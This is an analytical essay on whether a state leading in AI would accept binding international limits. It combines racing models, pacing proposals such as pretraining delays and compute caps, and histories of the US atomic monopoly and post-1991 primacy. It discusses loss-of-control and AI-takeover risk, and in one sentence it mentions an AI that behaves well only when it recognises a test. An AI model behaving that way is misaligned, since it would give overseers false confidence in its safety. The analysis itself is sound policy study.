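With a shared loss of 10, accelerating is always better. With a loss of 30, the country should hold back if it is more than 67% confident that its rival will too. With a loss of 200, that threshold falls to 10%. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about imperfect inspections therefore depends on the danger being very large and both governments recognising it.

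A permanent lead would make racing more tempting. If the winner received 200 and the loser nothing, a country would gain 50 by accelerating alone, and a shared loss of 30 would no longer deter either country.

In this model, no shared harm is large enough to make a country hold back once its rival accelerates, because the country will suffer that harm either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example, a country would hold back even against an accelerating rival if joining the race added more than 20 to the harm.

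In another version, the countries set a fixed pace and receive smaller benefits in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The countries can then keep holding back if careful development earns each of them at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn each of them at least 10 more per round. The countries have less reason to hold back as AGI gets closer because they have less time left to enjoy the ordinary benefits of caution.

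*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of how careful the winner of a race to build the first powerful AI would be. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

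If everyone's capabilities are known, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that leads by 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it took more care, the runner-up could benefit by cutting its own safety and winning. With enmity of 0.5, a team with the same lead chooses a safety level of 0.6. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution without any agreement.

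In the model, information can also raise the risk of disaster. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. Treaty inspectors would therefore do better to report whether states are complying without revealing how close each is to winning.

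### How large would the risk have to be?

The small model used earlier gives a rough idea of how much risk would make binding worthwhile. A permanent lead is worth 200 to the leading state, and binding itself is worth 140. Suppose it can secure a permanent lead only by racing alone to superintelligence, with a chance *q* of losing control at the start. If *V* is the value it places on losing control, then:

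value of racing = 200(1 − *q*) + *Vq*

If cooperation is completely safe, binding is better when *q* is greater than 60 / (200 − *V*). If losing control leaves the state with nothing, *V* is 0 and the threshold is 30%. If losing control is far worse than having nothing, as human extinction presumably would be, the threshold is lower. It is 5% when *V* is −1,000.

However, cooperation may not be safe, because a joint project could also lose control of its AI, or a treaty could fail to stop someone else from building a dangerous system. The last column of the table uses a 10% chance of losing control despite cooperation.

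| Value placed on losing control | Risk that makes binding better if cooperation is safe | Risk that makes binding better if cooperation carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 37% |
| −200 | 15% | 23.5% |
| −1,000 | 5% | 14.5% |

A high risk of losing control therefore justifies a state in binding itself only if cooperation would reduce that risk substantially. A state that valued loss of control at −1,000 would still prefer to race if a treaty reduced the risk only from 14% to 10%.

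Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may be much lower than the real one. If losing control is valued at −1,000, cooperation is safe and racing carries a 20% risk of losing control, then racing is worth −40, compared with 140 from binding. But a government that thinks the risk is 2% will value racing at 176 and race. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intended. They also warn that early success in aligning AI could make governments complacent. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test could add to that false confidence.

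A government may race to develop AI even if it accepts that it could lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

### Spending a lead on safety

A leading state worried about losing control of AI could also slow down on its own. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it can "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far ahead does give up some speed for safety.

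The risk of losing control can also make binding unnecessary. Suppose the leader values loss of control at −1,000 and puts the risk at 5%. Racing is then worth 140, the same as safe cooperation. If waiting a year would reduce the risk to 1%, the delayed attempt would be worth about 179, even if the state gained nothing during that year. A leader that could safely wait would prefer to do so alone, without binding itself by rules.

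Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could carry out Aschenbrenner's plan. The country would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, and then choose to use its lead for safety. The models assume that a leader will be careful if it can do so without losing its lead, but a government that sees little danger has no reason to slow down.

A company's voluntary delay may gain little time, as a recent decision by Anthropic shows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development and describes steps the company has taken. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its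 weights. No safety incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its model gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Delaying one stage of training has a limited effect if other research continues.

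Other measures could provide more time. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this idea with the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

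| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

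These figures are only roughly comparable because they concern different milestones, and the waiting periods would apply to every new model. They also come from a small group of related models. Still, Gould and Bostock plausibly attribute the modest effect of waiting to the fact that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Whether a leader can make AI safe enough on its own depends on how much time that takes. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is too short for that, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Larsen and Dean likewise think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover,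 and they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

An American slowdown may use up less of the lead than its full length, because it could slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If a year of American caution slowed China by six months, it would use up only six months of the lead. That would help, but it would not provide the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

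A state has the most reason to bind itself when its lead is short compared with the time needed to make AI safe. A state with a permanent lead could take that time without an agreement, provided that no weaker state could build a dangerous AI in the meantime. The risk of losing control therefore restores the incentive mainly for a state that does not yet have a permanent lead and would have to take that risk to get one.

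### Limits on building and limits on use

An agreement to reduce the risk of losing control of AI needs to limit how states develop it, but not what they do with AI they can control.

In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. It builds stronger AI more slowly but sells more of what it already has. Its customers could include armed forces. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for shared limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. The limits would have served their purpose once developers reached the agreed milestone.

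| Limit | Does it reduce the risk of losing control? | Does it protect weaker states if the leader keeps control? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Yes, if researchers use the extra time well | Only by delaying a decisive advantage |
| Joint pause until monitoring improves | Yes | Only until the pause ends |
| Lasting ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes, if no other technology gives a decisive advantage |
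| Rules against using AI to coerce other states | Not much | Yes, if someone can enforce them |

A leader that fears only losing control of AI would have good reason to accept the first two limits. It would accept a lasting ban only if it thought nobody would learn to control superintelligence, and its fear would give it little reason to accept rules on use. If researchers solved the control problem, the leader would have a reliable tool for domination and would no longer need joint limits for safety. Weaker states would then need protection most, but the leader would have lost its reason to cooperate.

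States can also reduce the risk without limiting their power. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would similarly protect the leader from other countries' mistakes, but it would give those countries no say in how the leader used its own AI.

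Weaker states may have some leverage, however, because even a state that cannot win the race might build an AI it cannot control. The leader would then have a reason to offer that state something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse such a bargain, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue a risky technology. The lagging state can resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement, so the bargain can be self-enforcing.

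They find that when the rewards of being first are high, states can strike a bargain to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A permanent lead could be too large for such a bargain. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could also shut down a weaker state's dangerous project by force and give it nothing in return.

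## How have leading states acted when they thought their lead might last?

If leading states bind themselves because they expect to decline, officials who expect to lose a lead soon should accept limits more readily than those who expect to keep it. Three periods of American history can be used to test this: the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the competition over AI in 2025 and 2026.

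Three cases can show whether the insurance motive appears in what officials wrote and did, but not how often it determines policy. All three concern one country, and much else changed along with its expectations about its lead. None of these leads is known to have been permanent, so the cases are evidence about how officials act when they believe a lead will last. The atomic monopoly is the most useful case because officials in the same government disagreed about how long it would last.

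### How long would the atomic monopoly last?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. They ranged from two years to never.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the US government's wartime science, gave one of the shortest estimates of how long the lead would last. In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, they told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that a rival could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that only an international agreement could provide security. They proposed that countries exchange all scientific information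 freely and that an international organisation have access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military facility in the world, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave one of the longest forecasts. In November 1945 he told the Senate that a secret Soviet programme would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb, "more likely the latter". He had already argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the United States would be much safer, and peace more likely, if it kept its lead.

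The table adds Stimson, the physicist Leo Szilard and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

| Forecaster | Date | Expected time of a Soviet bomb | View of international control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Within three or four years | Strongly in favour |
| Stimson | September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | In favour, beginning with a direct approach to Moscow |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | Strongly in favour |
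| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | Only if fully enforceable; otherwise American supremacy |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | None; negotiations had already failed |

The contrast between Groves and the scientists fits the insurance theory. The model used earlier shows why their different forecasts could lead to different choices. Binding itself would leave a leader about 54 better off than dominating if it knew its lead would last exactly four years, but about 10 worse off if it knew the lead would last exactly 20.

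Some officials stated the insurance motive openly. In a 1945 memorandum in the State Department's files, one official wrote that the monopoly would almost certainly end within twenty years and that this should guide American foreign policy. Twenty years was soon enough to persuade this official. That is consistent with the model if the official was slightly more patient, with a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.95, because binding is then the better choice even when the lead lasts exactly 20 years.

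However, the policies may have shaped the forecasts rather than the reverse. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured early dates for the Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured late ones. Groves wanted the United States to stay ahead, and a late date made that look achievable.

Groves did have one good reason for his confidence, which few others knew. Through a secret organisation, the Combined Development Trust, he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also controlled who could see this figure. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern atomic energy, found that his secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging his forecast inside the government.

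Stimson's views fit the theory less well. He told President Truman in April 1945, in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, that the United States almost certainly could not remain the only atomic power indefinitely. But his view of what to do about this changed repeatedly. In July he wanted the United States to cooperate only after the Soviet Union liberalised its political system. By September he had dropped that demand and proposed an agreement in which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb and the West would not use it.

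Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this last change to Stimson's growing fear of the bomb and his recognition that Moscow would never accept the earlier terms. They add that he was about to retire and may have wanted a legacy. His reasons did not include a new forecast. In September, he argued in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build the bomb mattered far less than whether it would then be a cooperative partner.

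Public opinion is stronger evidence against the theory. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the atomic bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. So most people expected to lose the lead and still wanted to keep it while they could.

### Who would have disarmed first?

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. Consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, then drafted an American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would have a large advantage if the system collapsed.

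Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with a conservative reputation, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the authority but made the plan tougher. As Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, explained it to the commission, events would happen in this order:

- Countries would agree on a charter for the authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. Its inspectors would have free access to every country.
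- Countries would agree on severe punishments for violations, and no great power could use its veto in the Security Council to protect a violator.
- Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its knowledge of how to make them.

If the United States had completed all three steps, it would have bound itself far more tightly than in any of the other postwar institutions. It would have given up its most powerful weapon and its veto over punishment for building another. But it would have given up the weapon last. Baruch told the commission that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon.

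The Soviet Union also wanted more than verbal assurances. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted in the early stages and then withdraw.

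Even Americans who favoured international control of atomic energy wanted to keep making bombs or their ingredients during the transition. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (reproduced by the Nuclear Museum) did not require the United States to stop production when the plan began. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Vannevar Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the country keep producing the explosive material, partly because power stations might use it later. Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, analysed the case for stopping immediately (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, *Weekly document 14 Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture 1946*, 2012), but Baruch's proposal did not include an immediate stop.

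The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first | Inspection and international control | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | The international community, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws |
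| Security Council veto | Does not apply to violations | Applies to all atomic matters |

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had no purpose without Soviet participation.

### Why did the plan fail?

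Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would probably have been enough to defeat the plan. One was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the Soviet plants that American bombers would need to hit in a preventive attack. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its allies to dominate the new authority. A Soviet physicist who advised its delegation wrote that any such organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

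Stalin was also unlikely to accept any form of control. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either.

Confidence in a long lead weakened American support for an agreement, as the insurance theory predicts. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his associates would make no large concessions because they preferred having no agreement, which they thought would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades. Many other policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead and were sure the United States would win an arms race over that period. Even if American officials had expected a shorter lead, the outcome would probably have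 been the same, since that would not have changed Stalin's mind.

Truman is a harder case for the theory. According to War on the Rocks, he thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, yet he let the United States offer to give up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that public pressure had already led him to endorse international control in principle. The plan also required little of the United States in its early stages, so he could look cooperative at low risk. By mid-1946 he had lost interest because he had decided that concessions would not restrain an aggressive Soviet foreign policy.

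### What happened to the forecasts?

The Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. If Bush and Conant were counting from the American test, their estimate was almost exactly right. The CIA's most probable date was nearly four years too late, and Groves's forecast to the Senate was late by at least eleven.

The test surprised nearly everyone, including people whose forecasts had been close. The National Security Archive notes that American analysts did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. A few weeks later, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that his agency had been wrong by only a few months, but he could say this only by using the earliest date the agency had thought possible instead of the date it had thought most probable.

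Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to predict that the Soviet Union would take longer to build an atomic bomb, which made their forecasts worse. Groves was right that the Soviet Union lacked uranium and modern industry, and these shortages slowed it down. But he did not allow for what Stalin was willing to impose on a poor and exhausted population to overcome them. Uranium also turned out to be fairly common once governments looked for it.

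An AI leader might make the same mistake if its best-informed officials know every obstacle they overcame and underestimate how a determined rival could get around them. In the small model, this mistake is much more harmful than the opposite one. A leader that dominates because it expects to lead for 20 years, but is overtaken after four, is about 54 worse off than if it had bound itself. A leader that binds itself because it expects to lead for only four years, but leads for 20, is only about 10 worse off than if it had dominated. If the lead is permanent, however, binding is the more harmful mistake, because it leaves the state 60 worse off.

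### Why was there no atomic conquest?

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or to destroy its atomic programme. Some Americans wanted it to, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually associated with pacifism, also argued for threatening war while the monopoly lasted.

No treaty or institution would have stopped the United States from using force to keep its atomic monopoly, so self-binding cannot explain why it did not. Zaidi and Dafoe give several other reasons, the most important of which is military weakness. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196. Secrecy was so strict that the officers who wrote the plan did not know how few bombs there were. They also lacked good information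 about where Soviet atomic plants were.

The Soviet army still had about 175 divisions after demobilising and could probably have occupied Western Europe for at least a year, so an attack on a few plants would probably have led to a long general war. The American public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate the country's principles.

American officials who expected the nuclear monopoly to last for many years saw no need to attack the Soviet Union soon. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union had the bomb and the American advantage was shrinking. Believing that the lead would last thus made officials less eager either to give it up in negotiations or to fight to keep it.

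The monopoly was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage, at least in its first years. Its peaceful use is weak evidence about what a state would do if it could disarm its rivals quickly and safely.

### Did American leaders expect primacy to last after 1991?

The American lead after the Soviet collapse was broader than the atomic monopoly because it was economic and political as well as military. Ikenberry notes that it also grew over the next decade, because the American economy expanded faster than those of Europe and Japan.

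Officials began planning to preserve this lead almost immediately. In early 1992 the Defense Department drafted a classified document, the Defense Planning Guidance, whose first objective was to prevent a new rival from emerging. Newspapers published parts of the draft in March. After criticism at home and abroad, the George H. W. Bush administration rewrote it in more cooperative language.

Ten years later, George W. Bush's administration published a similar aim in its 2002 National Security Strategy. It wanted American forces to be strong enough to dissuade any other state from trying to equal them. It also claimed a right to use force against threats before they had fully formed. Ikenberry describes the underlying vision as the United States providing security for the world but refusing to play by the same rules as other states.

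Neither document shows that the officials behind it thought American primacy was permanent. A government that plans to prevent a rival from emerging must think one could emerge. These officials seem to have believed that the lead would last if they protected it but might not otherwise.

Former president Bill Clinton stated the insurance motive plainly in a speech at Yale University in October 2003. He argued that the United States should build a world of rules and partnerships that it would like to live in once it was no longer the only superpower. Because he gave the speech after leaving office, it is imperfect evidence of why he acted as he did while president.

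The table compares what the United States did in the two periods.

| Period | Joined or widened | Refused or left |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 2000 | North American Free Trade Agreement, World Trade Organization, Chemical Weapons Convention, first eastward enlargement of NATO | Treaty banning landmines, treaty banning nuclear tests, Kyoto Protocol on climate change |
| 2001 to 2004 | Nuclear arms treaty with Russia, second and larger eastward enlargement of NATO | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, International Criminal Court, Kyoto Protocol |

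US policy changed in roughly the direction the insurance theory predicts. Clinton, who expected decline, took the United States into more demanding institutions. George W. Bush, whose strategy was to preserve American primacy, left a major arms control treaty and renounced the US signature on the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

Expectations outside government also shifted toward a lasting American lead. In 1990 the columnist Charles Krauthammer called American dominance a "unipolar moment" and expected other powers to catch up in perhaps a generation. In 2002 he wrote that the moment had become an era. The political scientist William Wohlforth had already argued in a 1999 article that the new distribution of power was likely to last.

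But the belief that American primacy would last does not explain several of the refusals well. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and the treaty banning nuclear tests, but Senate opposition kept him from ratifying either. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The senators held different views on how long American primacy would last, so the expected economic harm is a better explanation. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the test ban. The American constitution requires a two-thirds majority for treaties, which makes it hard for a president to bind the country even when he wants to.

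The terrorist attacks of September 2001 make it even harder to isolate the effect of expectations. Ikenberry argues that terrorism divided the United States from its allies because it threatened them in different ways, whereas the Soviet Union had threatened them all. The wider gap in power also made the United States less dependent on agreement. Both changes would have encouraged unilateral action even if American officials had expected their country's power to fade. The record after 1991 is therefore consistent with the insurance theory but supports it only modestly.

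### What do American and Chinese leaders say about AI?

American officials have openly said they want a lasting lead in AI. A January 2025 executive order made it national policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". At an AI summit in Paris the following month, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States led in AI and that the administration planned to keep it that way. In July the White House published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026 that the United States is leading China and all others "and will continue to do so".

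The same government has resisted international rules. The United States declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *The Next Web* reported that neither the United States nor China was among them.

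The United States' absence from the Paris Call shows little by itself. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but they accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. Signing would have required almost nothing of the United States, and refusing did it little harm. Kratsios's speech is better evidence of a general objection to shared authority over AI.

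The United States has preferred agreements with one country at a time. In the autumn of 2025 it signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that covered AI but were not legally binding. This resembles the hub-and-spoke pattern that Ikenberry saw in American relations with East Asia, though the new agreements commit the United States to even less.

There is little evidence that officials expect to lead indefinitely, though these policies look like those of a state that does. Officials have reasons to sound confident whatever they think privately, since confidence may attract investment, discourage rivals and help the government argue against regulation at home. They also speak of a race, which implies that China could win. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project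 to reach AGI first, which suggests that its members did not think the lead was already safe.

American chip policy is similarly unclear about whether the government expects its lead to last. Export controls are not self-binding, because they limit China rather than the United States. The government would have little need for them if it thought its lead would survive without them. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. He may have thought the lead could survive the sales, or he may have valued the money and goodwill more than the lead. Less than a year later, the government tightened the rules on chips in data centres abroad.

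The evidence that the lead will last is also weak, because the best public Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The lead could end without any single event revealing it, whereas the Soviet bomb left traces in the air that American instruments could detect. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of those capabilities are often wrong. American officials could therefore keep believing they had a lead for some time after losing it.

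China has taken the opposite public position on rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published an action plan for global AI governance that gives the United Nations a central role. A state in second place would be expected to support such rules, because it gains more from limits on the leader than it gives up by accepting the same limits. China has also suggested Shanghai as the organisation's headquarters, which would increase Chinese influence. The proposals are therefore weak evidence of whether China would bind itself if it were ahead.

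China has asked for international cooperation on AI, but its draft export controls suggest that it might not share its technology as freely where it has an advantage. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, *AsiaOne* reported. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through websites and apps, and the rules would exempt technology that developers had already made public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. Even so, China has begun to guard its technology in a field where it has some advantages, such as open-weight models.

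### Preparing for decline or trying to prevent it

In Ikenberry's theory, a leading state expects to decline and prepares for it. In all three periods, influential American officials instead looked for ways to prevent decline. Groves bought up uranium, the planners of 1992 and 2002 wanted to discourage rivals from competing, and current officials restrict chip exports. In the small model, a leader that can prevent its own decline has less reason to insure against it.

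The atomic case is the only one of the three in which the attempt has clearly failed. Groves's control of uranium hampered the Soviet programme but did not give the United States anything like twenty years. This does not prove that chip controls will fail, because advanced chips are far harder to make than uranium is to find. But Zaidi and Dafoe also list reasons AI is harder to contain than the bomb was: private companies develop it, much of the research is public, and far more organisations can take part.

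The United States bound itself to its friends even while trying to prevent its own decline. It signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, when its intelligence agencies still expected its atomic monopoly to last about four more years. It enlarged NATO twice while planning to preserve its primacy. In these periods it found it much easier to accept limits alongside allies than limits that would protect a rival. Ikenberry's bargain was always mainly between the leader and its partners, but China has the most to fear from a permanent American lead in AI.

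The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the clearest example of a limit that protected a rival, because it left the United States open to Soviet retaliation. The United States accepted this limit in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons and could match any new American defences with more missiles. It withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and American primacy looked more secure than ever. The Bush administration cited the danger of missiles from terrorists and smaller hostile states, so the decision did not depend only on the balance of power. But Russia, weaker than the Soviet Union had been, objected to the withdrawal and could not prevent it.
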